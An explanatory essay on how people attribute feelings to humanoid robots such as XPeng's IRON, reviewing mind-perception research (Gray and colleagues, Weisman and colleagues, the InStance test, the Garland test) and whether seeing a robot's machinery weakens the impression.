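# How people attribute feelings to humanoid robots, and whether the attribution survives seeing the machinery

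## What it means to see feelings in a robot, and to see its machinery

People often respond to human-like robots as though the robots could feel. They wince when one falls over, apologise to it, or remark that it looks tired. Researchers in psychology and robotics study what triggers this response, how to measure it, and how much of it remains once people have seen the motors, met the operator or heard that the machine feels nothing. They can study how people attribute feelings to robots without knowing whether any robot has them.

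### The XPeng demonstration

A very public case of a company showing people the machinery came from XPeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars. On 5 November 2025, in Guangzhou, it presented a new version of its robot IRON, which walked across the stage like a fashion model. XPENG (2025) listed a humanoid spine, "bionic" muscles, flexible skin over the whole body and 82 degrees of freedom, meaning 82 independent ways of moving. Many people who saw the clips concluded that XPeng had put a woman in a suit. Some claimed to make out an ear under the covering, or the line of an undergarment, according to KrASIA's *Was there a person inside Xpeng's robot?*

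According to City News Service's *Too Human to Be a Robot*, XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, released a video of IRON's insides the next morning, showing its lattice-like muscles, its hand joints and the microphones in its head. That evening the company switched IRON on in front of an audience and cut open the covering on its leg, exposing the mechanical parts underneath. IRON then walked the stage again, as New Atlas reported in *Insanely lifelike robot cut open to prove it's not a human* (2025).

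Some people still doubted that it was a robot. Dao Insights' *Chinese company creates humanoid robot so lifelike* mentions sceptics who thought the suit contained a person with a prosthetic leg. One New Atlas reader was sure that he was looking at an amputee, and another complained that nobody had taken the fabric off the head. The sceptics had a point, because opening the leg showed only what was inside the leg. But the amputee theory also has to account for the video of the rest of the body, and the demonstration was about as good as a stage demonstration can be at showing that this was a machine.

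The cut doesn't show whether anybody saw feelings in IRON. Viewers doubted that it was a robot at all, and someone who thought there was a woman in the suit would have attributed the feelings to her. Once the doubt was gone, the same viewer might have seen only a machine, or might have gone on sensing somebody there. The press accounts record what people thought about a person inside, and no study has turned up that asked the audience about feelings, before or after the cut. IRON is therefore a good example of disclosure, but it provides no evidence about how disclosure affects the impression of feeling.

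### Mind perception, and the robots that prompt it

Mind perception is the judgement or impression that something has mental states, whether or not it has them. Researchers commonly divide it into experience and agency, following a survey that the next section describes. Experience is the perceived capacity to feel, for example, pain, fear, hunger or joy, and it is what people perceive when they see feelings in a robot. Agency is the perceived capacity to plan, act and control oneself. A viewer could watch IRON cross the stage and think that it knew where it was going, which is agency, but that it felt nothing from the scissors.

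Anthropomorphism is an observer's attribution of human characteristics, including mental ones, to something that is not human. Robot makers also use the word for a property of the robot itself. XPENG gives "extreme anthropomorphism" as its design aim, referring to the robot's build and movement, and hopes that this design will lead people to attribute human characteristics to the robot. KrASIA writes that He Xiaopeng told reporters that robots resembling humans are more approachable. Live Science quotes him in *Chinese company's new humanoid robot moves so smoothly* as saying at the launch that the synthetic skin would make IRON "feel warmer and more intimate". He was describing how the robot would feel to a person standing next to it. Researchers would have to measure whether that person then perceives a mind in it.

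A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape. An android is a humanoid robot that its makers want people to take for a human being, and it usually has artificial skin. The difference is one of degree. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) gives scores from ABOT, a collection of 251 robot images rated for human-likeness out of 100. Toyota's Human Support Robot, a domestic helper, scores 9.85. Nao, a humanoid, scores 45.92. Nadine, an android from the University of Geneva, scores 96.95, the highest in the collection.

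IRON doesn't fit neatly into this range. It has the skin and gait of an android but a curved display in place of a face, according to InfoCity's *Робот-гуманоид Iron от компании XPeng рухнул во время первого публичного показа* (2026), a Russian-language report. People took it for a person in a costume, which is a different mistake from taking Nadine for a woman.

### Four responses that share one description

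A report that people "see feelings" in a robot may mean that they believe the robot feels, speak as if it does, are moved by it, or treat it with care.

Belief is what a person would stand by on reflection. Asked whether the robot can be in pain, she says yes and means it.

Speech is much looser, so it is weak evidence of belief even when the speaker is sincere. newmobility.news' *Xpeng cuts open Iron robot on stage* (2025) describes the engineer exposing wires, servos and a steel-coloured skeleton, and in the next sentence calls the robot "she". In the headline of PC Gamer's *Xpeng CEO demonstrates the company's latest sashaying robot*, the chief executive cuts off its "flesh". Neither writer thought that IRON was alive, since both articles are about showing that it is a machine. When IRON later fell on its face at a shopping centre, He Xiaopeng compared it to a child learning to walk, InfoCity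 reports. XPeng says that the newest version, which has expressive eyes and a changing voice for showing emotions, can even get angry, though BGR's *Xpeng's New Iron Humanoid Robot Isn't A Toy* (2026) reports no sign of this in the live demonstration. "Get angry" could mean that the robot displays anger or that something in it is angry. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, observe that people also describe chatbots in the vocabulary of mental life without always knowing whether they mean it literally.

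Being moved means feeling an emotion such as sympathy, distress or tenderness. Filmgoers cry over characters they know do not exist, so people can be moved without believing that the feelings they see are real. Researchers call the emotion empathy when it responds to what another appears to feel. Observers can easily misread it. City News Service describes He Xiaopeng as visibly moved when the robot's leg was cut, and quotes him as hoping that it would be the last time. He may have pitied the robot, but New Atlas reports that he said on stage that his robotics team felt wronged and had not slept all night, so hurt pride on behalf of the engineers explains his emotion at least as well.

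People can treat a robot carefully without believing it has feelings. According to InfoCity, XPeng's staff rushed to steady IRON as it toppled at the shopping centre, but they were too late. In September 2026 He Xiaopeng presented an IRON with a staff badge as it walked off the new production line, according to Engadget's *XPENG's Iron humanoid robot walked out immediately after being assembled*. The staff may have been protecting an expensive prototype, and He may have wanted a good photograph.

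Distinguishing the belief that a robot has feelings from sympathy and careful treatment matters when interpreting experiments. A researcher who finds that people hesitate to strike a robot has observed careful treatment, and perhaps sympathy, but would need to ask a further question to learn what they believe. The distinction matters even more when people are shown the robot's machinery. A person might stop believing that the robot has feelings on first seeing its wiring, yet still wince when it falls. One study could then report that the impression of feeling disappears and another that it survives, and both could be right about what they measured.

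### Four ways of learning that it is a machine

"Seeing the machinery" is just as loose. It can mean knowing that the robot is a machine, seeing its parts, learning who controls it, or understanding the process that produces its behaviour. Doing one does not guarantee the others, although experimenters sometimes combine them, as in a study of children with the robots Kismet and Cog, discussed later.

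XPeng's audience had been told from the start that IRON was a machine, but many did not believe it. Cutting open the robot's leg to show the parts was meant to convince them. New Atlas reported a suspicion that someone inside was controlling the robot. The opened leg is evidence against that, but it doesn't rule out a person controlling the robot remotely. XPeng has since said that IRON runs its AI model onboard and can perform complex tasks without a remote operator, which Engadget reports as the company's claim.

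Whether there are feelings to see in a robot depends partly on who controls it. *Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* (2026) describes an android that stood among the public at Expo 2025, where visitors often talked with a remote operator through it. A visitor who heard amusement may have been right, because the operator could be amused. Opening up the android would have revealed its machinery, as it did with IRON, but not who was talking. Experimenters use the same arrangement in what they call a Wizard-of-Oz set-up, but hide the operator so that the robot seems to act by itself.

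Seeing the machinery is also different from understanding the process. KrASIA, translating the Chinese outlet 36Kr, attributes IRON's walk to its spine, its joints, a springy 3D-printed material called elastomer in the "muscles", and a large model trained on human gait data. Someone who looked under the covering could see at least part of most of these, but not the gait data. They would know that machinery moved the leg, but not that it moved like a person's leg because the model had learned from people walking. That explains why the walk looks human without referring to anything human inside the robot.

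Telling people that a robot has no feelings is different from showing them its machinery. It gives them a conclusion about the robot's mind, which they can accept or reject without learning anything about how the robot works.

### The Garland test

The best-known version of the disclosure question comes from Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014). Caleb, a young programmer, spends a week interviewing a humanoid robot named Ava to decide whether she is sentient. In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, the judge cannot see the machine, and it passes if the judge cannot tell its conversation from a human's. But Caleb knows that Ava is a robot. Her inventor, Nathan, tells him that "the real test is to show you she is a robot" and then see whether he still feels that she has consciousness.

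Garland explained the distinction in Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots*. Someone who checked his script had pointed out that a Turing test needs blind controls, so he wrote a speech in which a character says that Ava would pass the Turing test and that this is what comes after it. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, was one of the film's scientific advisers, and his book *Embodiment and the Inner Life* helped inspire the screenplay, according to Y Combinator's *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017). Shanahan's *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) has Nathan's line as its epigraph, and he later named the idea the Garland test. The test is whether a person will attribute consciousness to a system while fully aware that it is artificial.

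Pollak and colleagues describe three versions of the Garland test. In the weak version, the person knows that the system is artificial but may not know how it works. In the strong version, she also knows how it works at a reasonable technical level. In the anti-Garland test, the AI must repeatedly state that it is not conscious, and it passes if the person still believes that it is conscious and is trying to mislead her about this.

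The two tests cover only some of the kinds of disclosure. The weak test requires knowing that the thing is a machine, and the strong test requires understanding the process. Neither covers learning who is in control or seeing the parts, even though Nathan talks specifically about showing. "A reasonable technical level" is also vague. It could mean the level of the engineer who trained the gait model, or of someone who has read one news article about it.

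The three versions also differ in the response they require. Nathan asks what Caleb still *feels*, and Caleb could feel that Ava is conscious while judging the feeling to be an illusion. The anti-Garland test requires a person to believe both that the machine is conscious and that it is trying to mislead her, which means she attributes agency to it as well as consciousness. Read literally, the definition does not count it as a pass if she thinks the machine is conscious but honestly mistaken about itself, or if she blames its denials entirely on the company that trained it. All three versions concern consciousness, which is broader than experience in the sense of pain or joy, so a person might grant a robot some kind of awareness but doubt that it feels pain.

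Pollak and colleagues write that current AI systems have already passed the Garland test for a significant proportion of users. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Polling they cite elsewhere in the paper found that around 10% of adults believe AI is already conscious. That supports the claim for the weak version at most, since the figure does not separate respondents who understand the mechanism from those who don't.

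All three versions test the observer, as Pollak and colleagues point out. They write that the tests mark a psychological threshold, and that people have often misread even Turing's test as a test for consciousness in machines. The film is less clear on this, since Caleb's job is to find out about Ava, and so is some of the early commentary. For example, The Escapist quotes Shanahan calling Caleb's test "much better than the Turing Test" and presents it as a better way of evaluating AI.

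Researchers who want to test a machine for consciousness don't rely on visitors' impressions of it. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) divides their methods into behavioural and architectural tests. Behavioural tests can mistake mimicry for consciousness. Architectural tests check the system's internal organisation for features that theories link to consciousness, and can miss unfamiliar forms of it. The paper recommends combining the two.

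*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) describes a test that explicitly focuses on the observer, called the Reverse Mirror Test. The experimenter varies the apparent signs of a mind independently of what the system is like underneath, and looks at which of the two determines people's attributions. If people assign sharply different probabilities of consciousness when only the signs have changed, the experimenter has learned something about how people attribute consciousness. The Garland test instead changes how much the person knows, while the robot and its behaviour can stay the same.

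## How researchers measure the mind people see in a robot

Until 2007, psychologists generally assumed that people perceive mind on a single scale, from less to more. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) tested that assumption with an online survey, and the division between experience and agency comes from its results.

### Thirteen characters and 78 pairs

The survey had thirteen characters. Seven were living humans: a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The other six were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and the robot Kismet.

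Each respondent picked one mental capacity, such as the capacity to feel pain, and compared thirteen characters on it two at a time, making 78 pairs. They rated each pair on a five-point scale, with "much more" at either end and "both equally" in the middle. The study covered eighteen capacities and six personal judgements, such as which character it would be more painful to harm. 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

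In the survey, respondents saw only a picture of Kismet and a few lines of text, which Gray and colleagues reproduce in their supplement. According to the text, Kismet "perceives" social signals and answers with "his own signals", through gaze, facial expression, posture and babble. This wording attributes some perception and communication to the robot before respondents answer any questions.

The researchers then averaged the answers to give each character one score for each capacity, and calculated how the capacities correlated across the characters. Hunger and fear, for example, were closely correlated if the characters that scored high on one also scored high on the other. The researchers used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying dimensions that would produce these correlations, and found two. A capacity's "loading" on a dimension measures how closely it follows that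 dimension. Hunger loaded 0.97 on the first and 0.15 on the second, while self-control loaded 0.18 on the first and 0.97 on the second.

Gray and colleagues gave the name "experience" to the dimension that covers hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. "Agency" covers self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

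The capacities divide less neatly between experience and agency than the names suggest. Consciousness loaded 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency, so it could almost as easily have been grouped under agency, and joy was not much clearer at 0.67 and 0.60. The published loadings imply that each dimension accounts for about 48% of the variance after rotation, a last step that divides the same variance differently so that each capacity lines up with one dimension as far as possible. The paper's own figures, 88% for experience and only 8% for agency, describe the dimensions before rotation. The 88% means that a single scale from less mind to more would have described these thirteen characters fairly well.

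*Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (Weisman, Dweck and Markman, 2017) summarises the result that people rated the robot Kismet very low on experience and middling on agency. They rated God high on agency and low on experience. The common claim that people think robots can plan but can't feel comes from this result.

The claim goes a little further than the method allows, because respondents only compared characters with each other. A respondent who thought neither Kismet nor the dead woman could feel pain would have marked "both equally", and so would one who thought both could. Kismet's low experience score therefore shows that people thought it could feel less than the other characters, but not whether they thought it felt nothing or a little. The HRI Scale Database (2025), an expert-reviewed catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot research, also notes that nobody formally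 validated the individual items, because the comparison format was unusual.

The two dimensions became so influential because of their link to moral judgement. Across the characters, reluctance to harm a character correlated 0.85 with its perceived experience and 0.26 with its perceived agency, while the belief that it deserved punishment correlated 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. If that holds for robots, someone who comes to see feelings in one should become more reluctant to hurt it, whether or not they think it can plan.

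### Body, heart and mind

Weisman and colleagues objected that people had misinterpreted the survey. Each respondent had ranked characters on a single capacity, so the results show how people tell characters apart but not which capacities they think belong together.

In the first study, 405 participants each looked at a photograph of either a beetle or a robot and rated it on forty capacities, from 0 (not at all capable) to 6 (highly capable). The researchers chose the beetle and the robot because people disagree about both, and those disagreements help show which capacities people attribute together, such as what else they attribute to a robot if they think it can feel pain. A second study repeated the first with 406 participants. In a third, people rated the beetle and the robot side by side, and a fourth covered 21 things, from a stapler to an adult human.

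In all four studies, the capacities fell into three groups. "Body" contained hunger, pain, tiredness, fear, consciousness and free will. "Heart" contained embarrassment, pride, guilt, telling right from wrong and self-restraint. "Mind" contained seeing, hearing, sensing temperature, memory, making choices and working towards a goal. Each group mixes some of what Gray and colleagues called experience with some of what they called agency.

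Weisman and colleagues repeated the original comparison task with 248 people and found two dimensions very like the original ones. They then used the same task to test their own forty capacities with 549 people, and again found two. The number of dimensions therefore depends mainly on whether people compare characters or compare capacities. Most of this evidence comes from adults in the United States, though Weisman and colleagues say in a later paper that American children have the same three concepts by the age of seven to nine.

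For robots the three-part version is more informative. People readily agreed that a robot could see things and sense temperatures, which count as experience in the broad sense, but denied it free will and a sense of right and wrong, which count as agency. Summarizing this as "low experience, middling agency" hides both the experience they granted and the agency they denied. The three-part version also helps in measuring the effect of showing people the machinery. If people saw a robot's wiring and stopped believing that it feels pain, but still believed that it sees, a questionnaire that averages pain and sight into one experience score would show only a modest decline.

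### Rating scales and the yes-or-no question

Most later researchers have dropped the paired comparisons and ask people to rate one robot instead. Ratings are easy to collect, and unlike comparisons, they let people say that the robot lacks a capacity entirely.

Later studies don't always reproduce the dimensions of experience and agency found in 2007. In *Edible agents with perceptible minds* (Shimoyama, Kume and colleagues, 2026), 1,094 people in Japan rated a wobbling gelatin figure with drawn-on eyes on the original eighteen capacities. In one video the figure gave advice in a deep male voice, and in another it babbled like a baby. As intended, the adviser scored higher on agency and the baby on experience. But consciousness and desire, which had grouped with experience in 2007, now grouped with agency. A researcher who copies the 2007 list of experience items may therefore be averaging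 ratings that don't group together among new participants.

A rating also leaves open what the person would say if pressed. Koban and Banks (2023), in *It feels, therefore it is*, reanalysed six studies, with 967 participants in all, in which people met or watched the same humanoid robot, called Ray. A hidden person controlled it. Participants rated Ray's capacities from 1 to 7 and also answered yes or no to whether it had a mind. Average ratings for the capacity to feel ran from 2.6 to 3.7, so on average people leaned towards denying that Ray could feel. Yet in five of the studies between 38% and 56% said that it had a mind. (For the remaining study the paper lists 70%, but its own regression on the same data implies about 30%, so the yes and no columns were probably swapped.)

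People who rated a robot's feelings higher were more likely to say it had a mind. Each extra point on the feeling scale multiplied the odds of a yes by about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance of a yes to about 64%. Ratings of social and moral capacities made no clear difference. Seeing feelings in a robot may lead people to grant it a mind, but it is equally possible that people who have just granted it a mind rate its feelings higher to be consistent. Koban and Banks acknowledge that studies that ask both questions in the same sitting can't distinguish between these explanations.

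### The InStance test

Another approach looks at how people explain what a robot does, without asking them about minds. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of predicting a thing's behaviour. People can use physics, use knowledge of what the thing was designed to do, or treat it as an agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett calls the third the intentional stance.

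*Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019) presents the InStance test, which is built around the humanoid robot iCub. Each of its 34 items shows three photographs of iCub doing something, with a slider between a mechanical explanation and a mental one. In one item, the mechanical explanation is that iCub lost its balance for a moment, and the mental one is that it was trying to cheat by looking at an opponent's cards. Participants can leave the slider anywhere between the two explanations, although people often describe the test as a forced choice.

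On a scale from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental), 106 Italian speakers scored 40.7 on average. Individual items ranged from 10 to 78. Among the 89 people who had no familiarity with robots, about 70% leaned towards mechanical explanations overall and 30% towards mental ones, and answers tended to cluster near the ends of the slider. Marchesi and colleagues also report that the average was significantly above 0, which they take as evidence that people sometimes adopt the intentional stance. That test is very easy to pass, because nobody can score below 0 and anyone who occasionally moves the slider off the mechanical end raises the average above it.

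The score of 40.7 is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. The researchers tried a version with a human in place of iCub, but participants found it strange to read about the calibration of a person's motors. The mechanical sentences were also less clearly mechanistic than the mental ones were mentalistic. Fourteen philosophy graduates rated the first drafts from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The mental sentences averaged 8.2 but the mechanical ones averaged 4.3, close to the middle, and the team rewrote fifteen of the pairs.

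Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, cut the test to twelve items after trying it on 353 French speakers. The remaining items fell into two sets, one showing the robot iCub with people (average score about 51) and one showing it alone (about 31). The same robot appears in both sets, so the score reflects the situation as well as the robot.

The test has two drawbacks for studying feelings. It asks about beliefs, desires and intentions, and a person could easily think that iCub wanted to see the cards but felt nothing on being caught. It also assumes that a mechanical explanation excludes a mental one, which Spatola and colleagues admit is only an assumption. This assumption becomes a serious problem after disclosure. Someone who has just seen iCub's motors may favour the mechanical explanation only because it is fresh in mind, while their impression that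 iCub has a mind stays as strong as before.

### Associations, bodies and money

People may hide what they think about robots, or not know. An implicit association test is meant to get around this by measuring how quickly they respond. Participants use two keys to sort words and pictures as fast as they can. In one round, robots share a key with words for feelings, and in another they share it with words for mechanical things. If a person is faster when robots and feelings share a key, the researcher infers that the two are linked in that person's memory. But a person can associate robots with feelings without believing that robots have them. The association might come from watching many films about sad robots, and it would probably persist after the person saw a robot's wiring, since the films would still show robots with feelings.

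Brain and body measures are also indirect evidence of the feelings people attribute to robots. *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* describes a brain-imaging study in which people interacted with a human, a robot and a computer program. Brain areas used to track others' mental states responded only to the human. This counts against the idea that people treat robots just like other people, but those areas deal with mental states in general, so the scans can't show whether someone attributes pain or joy in particular. *I Am Looking for Your Mind* uses pupil widening to predict whether a person will explain a robot's behaviour in mental or mechanical terms. But pupils widen with mental effort, and people can put effort into either kind of explanation.

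Measuring behaviour has the advantage that people have to give something up. In *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* (Oudah, Makovi and colleagues, 2024), 730 people played a game in which they could give some of their money to a robot partner, with no prospect of getting anything back. Each partner had a face somewhere between very machine-like and very human-like. Partners whose faces people rated higher on experience received more. Experience accounted for 91% of the variation, but that figure compares the averages for a handful of pictures and is a poor guide to any one person's giving.

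Other features of a face, such as its attractiveness, might also affect how much people give. So in a further experiment with 150 people, the team used written descriptions saying that the robot could or could not feel pain. People gave more to robots described as able to feel pain. This is better evidence that perceived feeling causes generosity, though some participants may have taken the description as a hint about what the experimenters expected. A gift, like other careful treatment, is also weak evidence that the giver believes the robot can feel, since someone might give out of politeness or habit.

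Nearly all of these studies used pictures, videos or text. *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* makes the general criticism that screens and written stories differ greatly from everyday encounters, and recommends using real robots. Studies without a robot in the room will miss any impression of feeling that depends on standing next to one.

### Whether people mean it literally

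In 2010, philosophers gave ordinary people short stories about robots to study whether someone who ticks "feels pain" for a robot means the same thing as when they say it of a dog.

Bryce Huebner described a character with either a human or a robotic body, and either a human brain or a computer processor. People were willing to say the character had beliefs, more or less whatever it was made of. When it had robotic parts, they were more reluctant to say it felt pain.

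Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery asked ordinary people and philosophers about a simple robot that picked out a red object or received an electric shock. Ordinary people tended to say that the robot saw red but did not feel pain. Philosophers were much less willing to say that it saw red. Many philosophers group seeing red with feeling pain because there is something it is like to be in either state, so they think a robot that lacks one should lack the other. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people don't group mental states this way. They suggested that people consider whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant, and don't attribute it to the robot if it is either.

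One reply is that "saw" is ambiguous. When we say that a camera sees a number plate, we mean only that it registers it. Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols argued that respondents were using the word in this sense, and found that people were less inclined to say that a robot saw a colour when they could say that it had detected it. Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan argued instead that the answers reflect what people think the robot is for. On this view, people attribute colour vision to a robot built for sorting boxes because it needs it for the job, and they might attribute other experiences to a robot with another job.

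The finding looks solid, because Weisman and colleagues got much the same split with a different method. Their participants said robots could see, and their answers put pain in a separate group. But their item "seeing things" can also be read as just detecting things. I think the ambiguity reply is the most important one for disclosure, because the two readings lead to opposite predictions. If people see a camera behind a robot's eye, they should become surer that it detects things, and perhaps less sure that it has any visual experience. "Feels pain" is less ambiguous, though a robot with pressure sensors might also feel a blow in the sense of detecting it.

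### Measuring what remains after disclosure

To find out whether people still attribute feelings to a robot after seeing its machinery, a researcher has to measure the attribution in people who have seen the machinery and in people who haven't. The numbers that follow are invented.

People watch a robot and rate its capacity to feel from 1 to 7, and the average is 4.0. The researcher assigns them at random to two groups. One group sees inside the robot, rates it again, and now averages 3.2. The control group spends the same few minutes on something that reveals nothing about the machine, and averages 3.8. The effect of disclosure is the difference between the two falls:

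(4.0 − 3.2) − (4.0 − 3.8) = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

Ratings drift for reasons other than disclosure, such as the novelty wearing off or people thinking harder the second time they answer. Without the control group, researchers would attribute the whole 0.8 to disclosure.

The average rating after people see the machinery is 3.2, compared with the 3.8 they would have given without seeing it. The percentage that persists depends on where the scale's zero is. Dividing 3.2 by 3.8 gives 84%, but on a scale that starts at 1, a rating of 1 means no feeling at all, so 2.2 points remain out of 2.8, or 79%. The average also doesn't show whose ratings changed. Everyone's rating may have dropped by 0.6, or one person in five may have dropped by three points while the rest stayed the same. In the second case, the impression persists fully for most people and largely disappears for a few.

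Now suppose the study was small, with 35 people in each group, and individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the effect would run from about −0.1 to 1.3. Because that range includes both zero and a large fall of 1.3 points, the study would be too small to tell whether disclosure made a difference. A careless writer would see that the result was not statistically significant and report that disclosure had no effect and the impression persisted, but by that reasoning anyone could show persistence by recruiting very few people.

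An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that there is no meaningful effect. Before collecting data, the researcher names the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.3 points in either direction, and then tests whether the data rule out an effect that large, usually by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.3 and 0.3. With 400 people in each group and an observed fall of 0.1, the interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.27, and the researcher could fairly say that disclosure had next to no effect. The small study correctly fails this test. The weak point is the choice of 0.3, because a seven-point scale gives no basis for deciding how many points matter. The researcher has to justify the margin in advance, for example by the gap between ratings of a plain robot and an expressive one.

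Published work on robots has treated a nonsignificant difference as evidence of no effect. In the experiment with written descriptions, Oudah and colleagues used two robot pictures and found no significant difference in giving between them (p = 0.76). They concluded that the descriptions cancel the effect of the picture. They may be right, but the study had 150 participants and no equivalence test, so the descriptions may only have made the effect too small to detect.

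In the gelatin study, Shimoyama and colleagues asked people how guilty they would feel about eating the figure. Guilt correlated 0.14 with perceived agency and 0.19 with perceived experience. They tested whether these two correlations differed, found no significant difference, and reported that mind perception had no significant relationship with guilt. But with more than a thousand participants, a correlation of 0.19 is far too large to be due to chance, so people who saw more feeling in the figure did tend to expect slightly more guilt about eating it.

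## Which features and behaviours make a robot seem to feel

Researchers study what makes a robot seem to feel by changing something about it, such as its skin or its reaction to a film, and checking whether people rate its experience and agency differently. Appearance is the easiest thing to vary because researchers can use pictures. Behaviour is harder to isolate, but it matters more to whether the attribution survives seeing the machinery, since a robot can keep behaving the same way after someone opens its casing.

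### From bare wiring to a human face

Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese (2016), in *Seeing Minds in Others*, used morphing software to turn a picture of a robot into a photograph of a person. They started with EDDIE, a robot head from Munich with visible wiring, blended it in steps of 10% into a smoother humanoid head made by Meka Robotics, and then blended that head into a human face. In an online survey, 160 people saw the images in random order and answered five questions about each on a scale from 1 to 7. The questions included whether the face looked alive, whether it looked as if it had a mind, and whether the agent would feel pain if it tripped and fell on hard ground.

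The ratings hardly changed over the first half of the series. The fitted average for pain began at 1.6 for EDDIE and rose by 0.05 per image, or about half a point by the time the robot was fully humanoid. The ratings climbed steeply once the image was around 25% human. The pain rating then rose by 0.59 points per image, compared with 0.44 for having a mind and 0.35 for being an interesting conversationalist.

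A second survey asked 158 people 39 questions about eleven of the images, in steps of 20%. The ratings again stayed nearly flat at first, but they began to rise markedly later than in the first survey, somewhere between 40% and 60% human. Ratings for emotions started lower than those for any other group of mental states and rose fastest. People more readily attributed cognitive skills to the mechanical head, and ratings for those skills rose least as human features were added.

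Martini and colleagues conclude that people first decide whether a thing could have a mind at all, and only then consider whether it feels pain or enjoys a joke. The evidence for a sharp threshold is weaker than this suggests. Two straight lines with a break between them fitted the data barely better than a smooth curve in the first survey, though clearly better in the second. If people made a single initial decision, all the ratings should also start to climb at the same point. Martini and colleagues report that they did, but in their own estimates for the first survey, the break for pain came almost three images later than the break for looking alive, and the two confidence intervals don't overlap. Some people may have been willing to call a face alive before they would say that it could hurt. In the second survey the breaks nearly coincided, so the delay for pain may not be a stable result.

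The first half of the series mainly adds a shell over the wiring and gives the head an oval outline, while the second half adds parts of a real human face. Martini and colleagues acknowledge that the break may come from their choice of three source pictures. People may simply have recognised a human being in the later images.

Covering the robot's wires with a shell made almost no difference to whether people thought it could feel pain. They hardly thought so even with the shell on, so exposing the wires again would have done little to weaken that belief.

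*Wall-E vs. Terminator* (Giebeler, Wahn and Wiese, 2026) found a different curve in a larger survey of real robots. It collected ratings from 300 people for all 251 robots in ABOT, the collection of images rated for human-likeness. Perceived experience rose with human-likeness and levelled off in the middle of the range. Body parts, facial features and surface details all helped explain perceived experience. These results are a better guide to robots in general than one morph between three pictures, though robots that differ in human-likeness also differ in many other ways.

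However, some of the experience that people attributed to robots may have been little more than detection. TU Berlin's page about the project defines sensing as being able to recognise something, especially through sight, hearing, smell, taste and touch, so the answers may be ambiguous in the same way as those about the robot that "saw" red.

### Faces and eyes

Broadbent, Kumar and colleagues (2013), in *Robots with Display Screens*, changed only the robot's face. A Peoplebot, a wheeled robot with a screen, took thirty people's blood pressure three times each. The screen showed a human-like face on one visit, a silver version of that face with blank holes for eyes on another, and only the words "healthcare robot" on another. The order varied from person to person.

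People rated the robot higher on experience with either face than with none. The human-like face also scored higher than the silver one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072), and with only thirty participants the study could easily have missed a real difference. Ratings of how alive the robot seemed averaged 20 out of 100 with no face, 31 with the silver face and 41 with the human-like face, so even the highest average was closer to "not alive" than to "alive". One participant found the faceless robot more honest in some ways, because the lack of a face made it plain that nobody was in there.

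Each participant saw all three versions and knew the study was about which robot people preferred. They almost certainly noticed that the face was what differed, and some may have adjusted their ratings to match what they thought the researchers expected. The silver face also differed from the human-like one in both skin and eyes, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

Jari Hietanen, Samuli Linnunsalo and Dennis Küster tested the effect of eyes alone, using an image generator to make realistic pictures of full-body humanoid robots, each with and without eyes (Dolan, 2026, *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind*). In the first experiment, 200 people each rated 24 pictures on four questions, including whether the robot could feel fear. They rated robots with eyes higher on both experience and agency. Eyes made more difference on child-like robots than on adult-looking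 ones. Robots with a screen for a face scored slightly higher than those with a moulded face, perhaps because people associate screens with advanced computing.

The second experiment in Tampere University's *Eyes affect our perception of a humanoid robot's mind* (2025) used implicit association tests. Fifty-one people sorted robot pictures with words about agency, such as "autonomous" and "mindless", and another 49 sorted them with words about experience, such as "sensitive" and "unfeeling". Both groups were faster when robots with eyes shared a response key with the words for more mind. The paper interprets this as evidence that eyes raise mind perception at an early, preconscious level. The sorting times make it less likely that people were only giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, but like other implicit tests, these measure associations rather than beliefs.

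The result could also reflect how odd a face looks with its eyes edited out. In *The eyes are the window to the uncanny valley*, participants saw a headshot of a person that was unaltered, had the nose cut out, or had the eyes cut out. They judged the person without eyes more likely than either of the others to lack the capacity for pain and fear. Their judgments of the person without a nose did not differ significantly from those of the person in the unaltered photo. Missing eyes therefore seem to matter more than facial damage in general. A robot designed without eyes may still seem more capable of feeling than one whose eyes were edited out, because nothing looks missing. That would apply to the early IRON, which had a curved display, though XPeng has since given the robot expressive eyes.

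Eyes can affect how alive a robot seems even without a human face. Kawabe, Akiyama and Yokosaka (2025), in *The influence of eye position on the animacy impression*, put eyes on the top surface of a small cube-shaped robot that moved about irregularly. The robot seemed more like a live animal, with intentions and moving under its own power, when the eyes were on the side it was moving towards than when they were at the back or side. The effect therefore depended on how the position of the eyes fitted the movement, which a still picture cannot capture. However, the ratings were of life and intention, which people attribute to many things without supposing that they feel pain.

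### Behaviour that looks like feeling

Movement can make an object seem to feel even if it has no eyes. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of geometrical shapes, and viewers described a large triangle as chasing a small one. The triangles didn't look like people, so the impression must have come from how the shapes moved in relation to each other.

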